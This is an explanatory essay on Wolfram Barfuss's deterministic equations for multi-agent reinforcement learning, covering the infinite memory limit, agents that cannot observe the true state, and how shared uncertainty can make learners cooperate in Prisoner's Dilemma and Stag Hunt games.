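# Wolfram Barfuss on reinforcement learning dynamics under partial observability and uncertainty

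## What are learning dynamics, and what does the infinite memory limit mean?

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent, which may be an animal, a person or a computer program, acts, receives a reward and shifts towards actions that brought higher rewards. When several agents learn at the same time, each changes the conditions under which the others learn, so the result is hard to predict. Learning dynamics are equations that describe how the agents' behaviour changes on average as they learn.

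Wolfram Barfuss, who leads a group at the University of Bonn, writes such equations and studies their consequences. His models are small, often just two agents with two actions each, and his results are about those models. He took a doctorate in theoretical physics in 2019 and held posts in Leipzig, Leeds and Tübingen before coming to Bonn in 2023, according to *Wolfram Barfuss*, his profile page at the university's Center for Development Research (ZEF). In *Learning dynamics*, a chapter of his lecture course, he points out that simulated learners are noisy, so a modeller has to run many slow simulations to tell a pattern from luck, and even then may not be able to explain why a run went as it did. He instead treats learners as a physicist would treat a cloud of jostling particles, by writing down their average behaviour and asking where it settles.

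### Games with changing states

The setting is a stochastic game. At each step the environment is in one of several states, and all agents choose their actions simultaneously. The state and the agents' actions determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. A stochastic game with only one state is an ordinary repeated game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and one with only one agent is a standard decision problem under uncertainty. An agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it picks each action in each state. Barfuss's early equations assume that every agent sees the true state, but he and Richard Mann relaxed this assumption in 2022.

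Barfuss (2021), in *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning*, gives a simple example with a single agent. The environment is either prosperous or degraded, and the agent can play safe or take a risk. In the prosperous state, the safe action always earns 0.5. The risky action earns 1 with probability 0.8, but otherwise the environment collapses into the degraded state, where the agent earns nothing until the environment recovers. Recovery requires the safe action, which works with probability 0.1 per step. If the agent considers only the next reward, it should take the risk, since an 80% chance of 1 is better than a certain 0.5. Playing safe becomes the better choice when the agent puts enough weight on future rewards. This weight is the discount factor γ, which runs from 0 to just under 1, and the threshold with these payoffs is about 0.81.

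### From trial and error to an equation

The agent does not know any of these numbers at the start and has to learn from what happens to it. In temporal-difference learning it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good action a is in state s, counting later rewards as well as the next one. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · δ

δ = (1 − γ) · r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

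Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state that followed, and max Q(s′, b) is the agent's estimate for the best action b available there. The temporal-difference error δ is the difference between what the agent expected and its new estimate based on this experience. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each error moves the estimate. The factor 1 − γ only keeps the estimates on the same scale as the rewards.

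The agent then needs a way to turn estimates into behaviour. Barfuss mostly uses the Boltzmann rule, which physicists know from the statistics of gases:

X(s, a) = exp[β · Q(s, a)] / Σ_b exp[β · Q(s, b)]

X(s, a) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and the sum in the denominator runs over all available actions so that the probabilities add up to one. The intensity of choice β sets how strongly the agent favours the action it rates best. At β = 0, it chooses all actions with equal probability. At β = 25, an action it rates 0.1 above another is about twelve times as likely to be chosen. Choosing the lower-rated action is exploration, and without it the agent could never discover that it had misjudged that action.

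Randomness here comes from the agents' choices and the environment's response. In *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019) showed how to average it out when the environment has several states. Physicists had previously done this mostly for games with one state.

They begin by putting the two rules together. If an estimate changes by α · δ, the Boltzmann rule multiplies the probability of that action by exp(αβδ) and then rescales:

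new X(s, a) = X(s, a) · exp[αβ · δ(s, a)] / Σ_b X(s, b) · exp[αβ · δ(s, b)]

Next, they let the agents play K steps with their policies held fixed, and only then make one update, using the average error over the whole batch. Now let K grow without bound. Provided the environment keeps coming back to all its states, the average over the batch turns into an exact expected value. The reward r becomes R̄(s, a), the mean reward for action a given the probabilities with which the other agents act and the state changes. The value of the next state becomes its true value under everyone's current policies, which follows from a set of linear equations. That leaves the old estimate Q(s, a). Running the Boltzmann rule backwards gives (1/β) · ln X(s, a) plus a term that is the same for every action and therefore cancels. The averaged error is

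δ̄(s, a) = (1 − γ) · R̄(s, a) + γ · Q̄(s, a) − (1/β) · ln X(s, a)

where Q̄(s, a) stands for the expected value of the best action in the next state. The estimates have dropped out. The current policies alone determine the next ones, and the same starting point always leads along the same path. The last term does the work of exploration: the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so subtracting it pushes a neglected action back up.

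Such a path need not settle. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths tested the equations on a version of Matching Pennies, a game like a penalty kick in which keeper and kicker each choose left or right. The keeper wins if the sides match, and the kicker wins if they differ. In the two-state version, the players sometimes swap roles, depending on one player's moves. With β = 5, γ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.02, the learners settled after about 600 updates at a fixed point where both played each side half the time. At a learning rate of 0.8, they ended up in a limit cycle, a repeating loop of policies. Actor-critic learners, a variant whose averaged error has no exploration term, moved chaotically at the lower rate. The equations are deterministic, so the irregularity came from the agents' adjustments to one another.

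### Memory without bound

Equations of this kind already had an interpretation in biology, where the replicator equation describes how the shares of competing types change under selection in an infinitely large population. The economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed in 1997 that a basic learning rule leads to the same equation. But an individual learner is not a population, so it was unclear what sort of learner the equations described. In *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit*, a three-page paper for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, Barfuss (2020) proposed that they describe a learner with infinite memory of past experience. "Limit" is used here in the mathematical sense, with the size of the memory growing towards infinity.

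The agent uses its memory of past experience only to work out how to change its policy. The policy itself is memoryless, meaning that the agent chooses each action based only on the current state.

Barfuss tested the idea by comparing the equations' path with the paths of three learning algorithms, each updating its policy 100 times. He used two environments, the one-agent choice between risk and safety and the two-agent Matching Pennies game.

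- Sample-batch learning plays out the derivation literally. The agent acts on one table of estimates, which stays fixed for K steps, while a second table absorbs the new experience. At the end of the batch the agent updates the first table, discards the batch and starts to collect another.
- Correlated experience replay moves the batch into the agent's head. The agent stores its experiences and goes over them again at each update, so it does not have to live through thousands of fresh steps every time. It replays experiences that are correlated with each other.
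- Ordinary experience replay does the same without the correlations.

| Algorithm | Batch size K | Interactions needed | Match with the equations, one agent | Match with the equations, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-batch | 50 | 5,050 | loose | loose |
| Sample-batch | 500 | 50,500 | closer | closer |
| Sample-batch | 5,000 | 505,000 | close | close |
| Correlated replay | 5,000 | 5,100 | close | poor |
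| Ordinary replay | 5,000 | 5,100 | poor | poor |

Sample-batch learning approached the equations as K grew, but it needed half a million interactions for 100 policy changes. Correlated replay needed about a hundredth as many and still tracked the equations well in the one-agent task. With two agents, it did no better than ordinary replay.

Barfuss traces this failure to the other agent's actions, which correlated replay ignores. In the one-agent task, the odds of collapse and recovery never change, so old experiences are as useful as new ones, but in Matching Pennies an experience from fifty updates ago shows which action was rewarded against an opponent whose policy has since changed. The equations avoid this problem because R̄(s, a) averages over the other agents' actions under their current policies. To compute this average, an agent would have to remember enough of everyone's actions.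 Barfuss therefore concludes that the equations describe learning with an infinite memory of joint actions, even though he derived them from learners that take no notice of each other.

In the 2021 paper, sample-batch learners count how often each state follows each action and add up the rewards. With an infinite batch, these records amount to a perfect model of the environment, including how the other agents behave now but not how they will learn. Barfuss therefore reclassifies the equations as model-based learning, in which an agent learns how its world works and uses that knowledge to plan, even though the equations started from a model-free algorithm.

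The same paper shows how much memory is enough in practice. In the one-agent task, γ was 0.9, which makes playing safe the better choice, but the agent started out playing safe only 20% of the time. With K = 50, it never learned to play safe in the prosperous state. With K = 500 it did, but its learning path differed from the one the equations predict. With K = 5,000 the two paths were almost identical. Errors in the estimated rewards and transitions shrank in proportion to 1/√K, so halving them takes four times the experience. Errors in the estimated long-run values shrank more slowly. Limit cycles were harder to match than fixed points because small errors accumulate around a cycle. These figures come from two-state environments, and Barfuss expects rarely visited states to make the learning noisier.

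Storing experience is one way for an agent to obtain the averages. In the lecture chapter, Barfuss gives others, including an investor who splits a sum across all the options in proportion to the policy and so samples every option at once. He also argues that the averaged learner is a better model of people than the original noisy learner, because people build a picture of the world and don't forget each experience as soon as they have used it. That seems fair, but people lack the averaged learner's perfect picture of what everyone is currently doing.

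### What the averaging leaves out

Removing chance can also change the outcome of learning. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studies two agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents saw what each had done in the previous round, which gives four states. They followed a simpler rule than the Boltzmann rule, taking the action with the highest estimate except for a small fraction ε of the time, when they chose at random.

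Only three pairs of policies can be stable under this kind of learning. In one, both agents always defect. In another, each cooperates only if both cooperated in the last round, so a single slip tends to end the cooperation. The third is Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which also returns to cooperation after both have defected, so cooperation survives mistakes. Barfuss and Meylahn first ran the deterministic equations from 250 random starting points, with a discount factor of 0.99. At best, 40–50% of these led to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, and only with learning and exploration rates below about 0.1. They then reintroduced randomness by using finite batches of 2,048 or 4,096 steps, with 1,000 runs each. The share of runs that reached Win-Stay, Lose-Shift rose to over 80%. This took on the order of 100,000 steps, compared with a million for agents that updated after every step.

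The starting point of a learner with infinite memory determines where it ends up, so if the path from there leads to defection, the learner will defect. A learner with incomplete information fluctuates, which can push it off that path. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that runs collect at Win-Stay, Lose-Shift because it is the hardest of the three strategies to dislodge, but they had no theory of the fluctuations to prove this.

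In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) later derived that the noise in learning shrinks as one over the square root of the batch size. They also derived that, in a simple coordination game, the rate of switching between mutual defection and mutual cooperation falls exponentially with batch size. In their simulations, learners with small batches escaped from defection sooner. By this account, learners with an infinite batch would never escape. But less memory may not always be better for cooperation. When Barfuss and Meylahn varied the batch from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, they found no consistent effect, and too much exploration (ε = 0.3) undermined cooperation whatever the batch size.

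In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) point out the other, more basic omission. The 2019 equations describe batch learning, not the classic algorithm, which updates after every step. A step-by-step learner corrects only the estimate for the action it has just taken. An infinite batch includes every action, however rare, so a batch learner updates all its estimates together.

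To see how much this matters, they tested the Prisoner's Dilemma in its simplest form, with one state, agents that cannot see earlier rounds, β = 1 and α = 0.01. The 2019 equations predict that, whatever the discount factor, both agents will settle within a few hundred steps at a fixed point where each cooperates about 23% of the time. Real step-by-step learners with γ = 0.8 behaved differently. In one run that began with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the agents appeared to settle on mutual cooperation for about two million steps. Then cooperation broke down, and they eventually went into oscillations that did not stop. Another run, in which both agents began near 0.5, reached the oscillations after about 70,000 steps.

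This happens because the agents' estimates go stale. An agent that rarely cooperates rarely updates its estimate of the value of cooperating, and by the time it does, the other agent's behavior has changed. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss wrote new equations that weight each update by the probability of choosing that action. The fixed point stays in the same place, but it becomes unstable when γ is above roughly 0.75, and a limit cycle forms around it. The long spell of apparent cooperation also depended on the agents' starting estimates, and did not occur when these were very high.

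This cooperation differs from the kind that Barfuss and Meylahn found. Agents that cannot see the previous round cannot reward or punish each other, so nothing sustains the cooperation. However, seeing the previous round may not be enough to make it last. In a master's thesis, *Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from a Statistical Physics Perspective*, Goll (2026) reports the same temporary cooperation and oscillations in agents that remember the last round and learn about joint actions.

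In the 2026 conference paper *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, Geng, Barfuss and Chen include both of the missing pieces. They model large networks of learners with a noise term and with updates that depend on how often an agent picks each action. They find that when the learning rate is small, the states of the environment settle quickly while the estimates drift slowly. This gives some support to one assumption of the 2019 derivation, that agents gather experience much faster than they change.

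## How do the equations treat an agent that cannot see the true state?

The 2019 equations assume that an agent always knows which state its environment is in. Real agents often don't, a condition called partial observability. It covers both noisy observations, such as a fishing crew's rough idea of how many fish are left, and states that look the same, such as two rooms where a robot's sensors give the same reading. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that cannot tell two states apart has to behave the same way in both, even if it knows the best action for each.

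In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, Barfuss and Mann (2022) extended the equations to agents that cannot see the true state and tested them in five small environments. Three of these contain a single agent, so no other agent's learning affects the dynamics.

### The derivation

The simplest test is a coordination task with two states, left and right, and two actions, moving left and moving right. The agent receives a reward of 1 for moving to the other side and −1 for staying put, so it should always switch sides. But it perceives the wrong side with probability ν, the observational noise. At ν = 0 it sees the state perfectly, and at ν = 0.5 its observations carry no information about the state.

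The agent learns by the same temporal-difference rule as before, but treats its observation as the state. Its policy X(o, a) is the probability of choosing action a after observing o. Averaging the rewards is harder because they depend on the true state, while the agent chooses based on what it observes. To calculate the average reward for an action, the modeller needs to know how often the environment is in each state when the agent makes a given observation, and that depends on how the agent behaves.

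The derivation starts from the observation function O(s, o), the probability of observing o in state s. In the coordination task, this is 1 − ν for the correct side and ν for the wrong one. For example, suppose ν = 0.2 and an agent currently goes left 80% of the time when it sees "left" and 90% of the time when it sees "right".

Averaging over what the agent might see in a state gives its effective policy there:

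Y(s, a) = Σ_o O(s, o) · X(o, a)

The example agent goes left with probability 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.82 when it is on the left, and with probability 0.88 when it is on the right.

The effective policies determine how the environment moves between its states, and so the share of time P(s) that it spends in each in the long run. These shares have to reproduce themselves from one step to the next:

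P(s′) = Σ_s P(s) · Σ_a Y(s, a) · T(s, a, s′)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The example agent leaves the left side with probability 0.18 and the right side with probability 0.88, so it spends about 83% of its time on the left.

Bayes's rule now gives the probability B(o, s) that the environment is in state s when the agent observes o:

B(o, s) = O(s, o) · P(s) / Σ_z O(z, o) · P(z)

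The sum runs over all states z. When the example agent sees "right", it is on the left with probability 0.55. Its observations are 80% reliable, but it spends so much time on the left that most of its observations of "right" are wrong.

The average reward for an action weights the reward in each state, R(s, a), by these probabilities:

R̄(o, a) = Σ_s B(o, s) · R(s, a)

After seeing "right", the example agent gets an average reward of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 by going right and −0.1 by going left. For now, going right gives a higher average reward whatever the agent sees.

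The value of the next step is averaged in the same way, over the possible states and the agent's possible next observations. The averaged error and the policy update keep their old form, with observations in place of states. Each update changes X, which changes Y, P and B, so the modeller has to recompute those three after each update. With several agents, R̄ also averages over the effective policies of the others.

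Barfuss and Mann call B(o, s) a belief, but the agent never calculates it. The agent only averages its rewards over all the occasions on which it saw "right". In an infinite batch, the true states on those occasions occur in exactly the proportions that Bayes's rule gives, so the modeller needs the rule to predict what the agent will learn.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan did parts of this calculation in 1994. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, they used Bayes's rule and long-run state frequencies to find what Q-learning converges to when a single agent explores with a fixed policy. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, proved a similar result, with the same kind of averaged reward, for agents that act on short histories and use rules such as the Boltzmann rule. In both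 papers the state frequencies stay fixed because the exploring policy does, whereas in the 2022 equations they change as the agent learns.

### How this differs from tracking beliefs

The standard way to find the best policy under partial observability is to have the agent keep a probability for every state and update all of them after each action and observation. These probabilities form the agent's belief, which summarises its whole history. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, explain that an agent loses nothing by acting on this belief alone. They also note that the calculations are heavy and that the agent needs to know the rules of its environment, which a learner does not know. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, assumed a complete model of the environment and still found the existing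 algorithms highly inefficient.

In the coordination task, going left always ends on the left, whichever side the agent started from. A belief-tracking agent that knows the rules and remembers its last action therefore knows exactly where it is, and can collect a reward of 1 at every step even when its observations are useless. A memoryless agent with the same observations cannot average more than zero, because it doesn't remember what it has just done.

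Barfuss and Mann study the memoryless agent because they want to describe how simple learners behave, and they doubt that animals carry out elaborate belief calculations. Temporal-difference learning has more biological support, since dopamine signals in the brain resemble the prediction errors it learns from.

### Learning to change sides

The best memoryless policy in the coordination task is to trust the observation and go to the other side. The agent is right with probability 1 − ν and wrong with probability ν, so it earns 1 − 2ν on average, or 0.02 at ν = 0.49. Barfuss and Mann compared a more exploratory agent (β′ = 40) with a less exploratory one (β′ = 400), where β′ is the intensity of choice scaled so that β = β′/(1 − γ). The learning rate α was 0.01 and the discount factor γ was 0.9.

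| Noise ν | Updates to settle, β′ = 40 | Average reward, β′ = 40 | Updates to settle, β′ = 400 | Average reward, β′ = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 18 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.49 | about 600 | 0.013 | at most 250 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | about 580 | 0 | never settles | about −1 |
| 0.5, remembering the last action | not reported | not reported | at most 2 | 1 |

When the agent sees the true state perfectly, exploring less only speeds up learning. At ν = 0.49, exploring less still speeds up learning and also raises the reward. The more exploratory agent, with β′ = 40, gets a reward of only 0.013 because the two actions differ in average reward by 0.04, and with so small a difference the Boltzmann rule picks the better action just 83% of the time.

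At ν = 0.5, the less exploratory agent falls into a limit cycle. When it almost always goes left, it stays on the left and loses 1 at nearly every step. It earns 1 on the rare occasions when it goes right, so at the next update it switches almost completely to going right. It then stays on the right, again losing 1 at nearly every step, and learns to go left again. The reward of 1 it earns when it switches sides is negligible in an infinite batch of losses.

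Whether this happens depends on the size of the updates. Let r be the probability of going right, the same after either observation, and let L = ln[r/(1 − r)]. Going right then earns 1 − 2r on average and going left earns the opposite, so the update becomes

new L = (1 − α) · L + 2αβ′ · (1 − 2r)

Close to r = 0.5, this multiplies L by roughly 1 − α − αβ′. For β′ = 40 the factor is 0.59, so an agent that leans to one side gradually returns to the middle. For β′ = 400 it is −3.01, so each update overshoots to the other side and triples the lean, until the policy is nearly deterministic. At this learning rate the cycle appears when β′ exceeds 199. With a learning rate of 0.001, the agent with β′ = 400 would settle. Useless observations therefore lead to the cycle only if the agent also changes its policy drastically before it gathers new experience. Barfuss and Mann suggest revisiting the case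 with agents that learn while they act.

The equation also helps explain why the more exploratory agent takes 580 updates to learn to choose at random. It quickly stops favouring one side overall, but it may still act differently after "left" than after "right". This difference has no effect on reward at ν = 0.5, so only the exploration term shrinks it, by about 1% per update. Barfuss and Mann describe these two changes as a fast and a slow direction of learning. At ν = 0.49, the useful learning is in the slow direction, and the less exploratory agent swings back and forth for a while before its reward abruptly improves.

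Remembering the last action removes the problem. At ν = 0.5 and β′ = 400, the agent learned within two updates to alternate between left and right, which earns 1 at every step. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan had shown the same with the original version of the task, in which both states look identical. There, repeating either action leads to continual losses, choosing at random averages zero, and alternating wins at every step after the first. But memory works unusually well in this task because the last action reveals the state completely.

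Barfuss and Mann also checked the equations against simulated batch learners at ν = 0.4 and β′ = 40. The learners used batches of 128 or 1,024 steps, and those with the larger batches followed the predicted path well. Solving the equations was about 100 times faster than running the simulations. Barfuss and Mann reported no such check for the limit cycle, where the assumption of an infinite batch matters most.

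### Finding the way by touch

The second test is a grid of 11 patches on which the agent can move north, south, east or west. Reaching the top right corner gives a reward of 1, and entering the patch below it gives a reward of -1. After either, the agent starts again on a random patch. With full sight, it can distinguish all the patches. With partial sight, it can detect only walls immediately to its east and west, which leaves it with six possible observations.

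The agent that could see the true state learned the optimal policy when it weighted the future heavily (γ = 0.99) and explored little (β′ = 50). It did worse with γ = 0.4 and β′ = 20, but the agent that could not fully see the state did better with those settings. Even at its best, the partly sighted agent earned about a tenth as much as the fully sighted one.

More exploration helps because a fixed response to an observation can trap the agent. If it always goes north when it detects no wall on either side, it will eventually get stuck against the northern wall, and some randomness gets it out. Sinha and colleagues also see it as an advantage that Boltzmann-type rules lead to random policies, which can beat deterministic ones when the agent cannot see the state. But exploration adds randomness everywhere, including where the agent would do better without it.

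Barfuss and Mann suggest that distant rewards are not worth much to an agent that doesn't know where it is. The agent's estimates of future reward may also be wrong. Singh and colleagues give an example in which two observations are both followed by the same third one, with no reward in between. A later reward of 2 reliably follows the first observation but not the second. Basic temporal-difference learning gives both the same value because it estimates their values from the observation that comes next. An agent with a low discount factor relies less on such estimates.

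Remembering one extra item, either the last action or the last observation, halved the reward gap to the fully sighted agent. Remembering the action gave only a slightly higher best reward than remembering the observation. The agent that remembered its last action did best with a high discount factor and more exploration, while the one that remembered its last observation did best with less exploration and was less sensitive to the discount factor. Near the edge of the high-reward settings, both took much longer to settle. Barfuss and Mann suggest using this critical slowing down, which the memoryless agent did not show, to guide the search for good settings.

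Memory does not always help. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analysed a control problem in which a hidden variable keeps disturbing the one that the agent observes and controls. The best memoryless policy performed only 10.4% worse than ideal control, but the equations for an actor-critic learner converged to a policy 35% worse than the best memoryless one. The learner attributed fluctuations caused by the hidden variable to the visible one, which distorted its value estimates. Giving it a memory of past observations made no difference in Gözel's experiments, but counting more actual rewards before using its own estimates did help. The learner and task differ from Barfuss's, but the result shows that an agent that cannot see the full state can fail to find a good policy even when one is available to it.

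### Harvesting with a coarse view

In the third test, the agent harvests a resource that regrows, such as a fish stock. The stock has between six and nine levels, depending on the version. At each step the agent takes nothing, a small harvest 20% below the largest possible regrowth, or a large one 20% above it. The large harvest always earns more immediately, but it can deplete the stock. Rewards fall to a tenth when the stock is at zero before or after the step.

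Barfuss and Mann merged neighbouring stock levels instead of adding noise, so the agent might see levels 0 and 1 as "low" and all higher levels as "high". They tried every possible grouping, from the exact view to one in which all levels look the same. This gave 32 views of the six-level stock and 256 of the nine-level one. For each view they averaged over 100 random starting policies, with γ = 0.9 and β′ = 25.

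Most coarse views lowered the reward, and the coarsest did worst, but a few views of intermediate detail raised it by about 1% compared with the exact view. Most coarse views also shortened learning by about 10%. The fastest ones all merged levels 0 and 1 but kept 1 and 2 apart. Barfuss and Mann found no clear pattern among the views that earned the most reward, so they could not say in advance which details an agent should ignore. The gains are small, and they are the best results out of many views. Still, this model has no penalty for seeing accurately, unlike an earlier one by Mark and colleagues, in which simple views can do better because accurate ones are penalized.

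A gain of any size seems odd given a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1951 and proved anew in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). One source of information is a garbled version of another if anyone with the better source could produce the worse one by adding noise or blurring distinctions. By this theorem, every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with the better source, whatever the decision, as *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. A coarse view of the stock is a garbled version of the exact view, so an agent with the exact view could copy anything that an agent with the coarse view does by ignoring the difference between the merged levels.

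However, the theorem compares the best that each agent could do, and a learner may not reach its best. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, stress that the guarantee depends on choosing the best action for every belief, and prove that more information can do harm under some other decision rules. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives a simple case. A risky action gains 20 if a statement is true and loses 30 if it is false, so it is worth taking only if the statement is more than 60% likely. The decision-maker starts at 50% and does not act. Mildly favorable news should then raise the probability to about 56%. Someone who overreacts and raises it to 62.5% takes the risk, loses on average, and would have been better off without the news.

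The harvesting agent makes no such error about probabilities, but it falls short of Blackwell's decision-maker in other ways. It keeps exploring, so it sometimes picks actions it rates lower. It also learns to maximise discounted reward, while Barfuss and Mann score it on its long-run average reward. With eight stock levels and the exact view, it earned as much as the best policy for its own discount factor, but a perfectly patient agent would have earned 1.9% more, or 2.4% more with nine levels. A coarse view can therefore raise the score without beating the best policy available under the exact view.

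Barfuss and Mann conclude that the successful coarse views make the agent act as if it were more patient than it is. That fits the worlds with eight and nine levels. With seven levels, however, the best patient policy and the best discounted policy both earned 1.3% more than the agent with the exact view, so impatience does not explain that agent's shortfall. Exploration is a likelier cause. For six levels, Barfuss and Mann report a 25% lead for the patient policy, but this is so far from the other figures that it may be a misprint.

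## Can shared uncertainty make learners cooperate?

The single harvesting agent gained at most about 1% from a blurred view. Two agents can gain much more, because what one agent fails to see also affects what the other learns.

In the uncertain social dilemma of Barfuss and Mann, two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. At each step, chance decides with equal probability whether they are playing a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. Barfuss and Mann, in *Non-linear dynamics of multi-agent reinforcement learning in partially observable environments*, give these payoffs:

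| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 each | 5 each |
| Both defect | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one defects | defector 6, cooperator −1 | defector 2, cooperator −1 |

The games differ only in what a lone defector earns. In the Stag Hunt, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to cooperation is to cooperate. The best response to defection is still to defect, so an agent's best action depends on what it expects the other to do. Each agent observes which game it is in, but the observation is wrong with probability ν. The agents' actions have no effect on which game comes next, so the discount factor does not matter.

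### Where the threshold comes from

Agents with perfect observation defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and usually learn to cooperate in the Stag Hunt, which gives them an average reward of 2.5.

Now suppose that one agent always cooperates. By cooperating too, the other loses 1 in a Prisoner's Dilemma (5 instead of 6) and gains 3 in a Stag Hunt (5 instead of 2). When it sees "Prisoner's Dilemma", it is really in a Stag Hunt with probability ν, so the average advantage of cooperating is

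−1 · (1 − ν) + 3 · ν = 4ν − 1

Ignoring exploration, this is positive when ν exceeds 1/4. After an agent sees "Stag Hunt", cooperating has an advantage of 3 − 4ν, which is positive at every noise level up to 0.5. So when ν is above 1/4, the best response to an agent that always cooperates is to always cooperate too.

This depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector earned 9 in the Prisoner's Dilemma instead of 6, the threshold would be 4/7, which is above the maximum noise level of 0.5, where observations are useless. The Prisoner's Dilemma also has to make up less than three quarters of the games. Shared uncertainty can help only if cooperation is the better choice on average across both games when the other agent cooperates.

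Against an agent that always defects, cooperating costs 1 in either game. Mutual defection therefore remains stable however noisy the observations are.

### What the learners did

Barfuss and Mann ran the equations from 100 random starting policies at each noise level, with β′ = 50. A little noise lowered the agents' rewards because they still cooperated only when they saw "Stag Hunt", but now sometimes misread the game. By the payoffs above, this policy earns 2.5 − 2ν(1 − ν), which falls to about 2.1 at ν = 0.25 and approaches 2 at ν = 0.5. At higher noise levels, the agents could also learn to always cooperate and earn 5. Over a small range of noise levels, they could end up with 0, about 2 or 5, depending on their starting policies. Beyond that range, they ended up with either 0 or 5.

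The threshold of ν = 1/4 is calculated for a partner that always cooperates, which is why the outcome worth about 2 survives above it. A partner that defects whenever it sees "Prisoner's Dilemma" also defects in some stag hunts by mistake. Against such a partner, cooperating after seeing "Prisoner's Dilemma" has an advantage of −(1 − 2ν)². This is negative for all ν below 0.5, so each agent does better by defecting on that observation if the other does.

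But as noise increases, this disadvantage shrinks from 0.25 at ν = 0.25 to 0.04 at ν = 0.4. Exploring agents then cooperate more often after seeing "Prisoner's Dilemma", which makes cooperation more attractive to their partners. Solving the equations for β′ = 50 shows that the cooperative outcome appears at about ν = 0.27 and the cautious one disappears at about ν = 0.36.

Even then, cooperation is not guaranteed. At ν = 0.5 the agents are effectively playing the average of the two games, in which a lone defector earns 4. Cooperating is the better choice only if the other agent cooperates more than half the time, whereas in a Stag Hunt that both can recognise, a quarter of the time is enough. If the starting policies favour neither action, about half of them should lead to mutual defection. The average reward over all starts would then be 2.5, which is what agents with perfect sight earn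 when they cooperate in every stag hunt. Noise just above 0.36 should give a higher average, because cooperating after seeing "Stag Hunt" is then the better choice as long as the other agent cooperates in about 40% of stag hunts.

Barfuss and Mann acknowledge that game theorists already knew such equilibria exist. They cite Levine and Ponssard's *The values of information in some nonzero sum games* (1977), which pointed out that more information does not necessarily raise payoffs when the players' interests only partly conflict. The learning equations add an account of which equilibrium the agents reach and how long they take.

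### Why learning slows near the threshold

Learning took much longer near the noise levels where the outcome changed. This effect, called critical slowing down, happens because the forces on the policy almost cancel out.

With the settings used here, each update changes the log-odds of cooperating by 0.5 times the advantage of cooperating, and exploration pulls them 1% of the way back towards zero. If one action is better by 1, the log-odds move by about 0.5 per update, and the policy is nearly deterministic after about two dozen updates. If it is better by only 0.02, they move by 0.01 or less per update, and the policy takes hundreds of updates to settle.

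Just above ν = 0.36, the cautious outcome no longer exists, but strategies still change slowly near where it was. Agents that come close to that point stay there for a long time before moving on to full cooperation. If the run were stopped too early, they would appear to have settled for about 2.

### When only one agent is uncertain

Barfuss and Mann next gave agent 1 perfect observations and added noise only to agent 2's. At low noise levels, agent 2's average reward falls to 2.5 − 2ν, while agent 1's stays at 2.5. Agent 1 gains as much from agent 2's mistaken cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as it loses from agent 2's mistaken defection in the Stag Hunt.

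Above the threshold, agent 2 always cooperates. Agent 1 cooperates in the Stag Hunt but defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it earns (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5 and agent 2 earns (5 − 1)/2 = 2. Agent 2 can't do better because it can't tell the games apart well enough.

Barfuss and Mann noticed that the change seemed gradual in this case, but with two uncertain agents it seemed abrupt and came at a higher noise level. They left the reason for future work, but the payoffs may explain it. Agent 1 cooperates in every stag hunt, so agent 2's advantage from cooperating after "Prisoner's Dilemma" is exactly 4ν − 1. With β′ = 50, the probability that agent 2 cooperates after that observation rises smoothly from 12% at ν = 0.24 to 88% at ν = 0.26. When both agents are uncertain, more cooperation by one makes cooperation more worthwhile for the other, so the change reinforces itself once it starts.

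The same payoffs show why agents would not choose to stay uncertain. The table gives one agent's average reward when the noise is high enough for uncertain agents to cooperate, assuming they do not end up in mutual defection.

| | The other agent is uncertain | The other agent sees the game |
|---|---|---|
| This agent is uncertain | 5 | 2 |
| This agent sees the game | 5.5 | 2.5 |

Seeing the game earns an agent 0.5 more whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both see it than if neither does. Choosing whether to see the game is therefore itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. Basar and Ho (1974) found a similar conflict in a model of two competing firms, where better information raised a firm's own profit and lowered its competitor's.

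Barfuss and Mann conclude that useful uncertainty may need outside regulation, for example by authorities that monitor the flow of information, or may have to be a feature of the environment. They doubt that it would evolve among competing individuals. This is an inference, since the agents in their model cannot choose how well they see.

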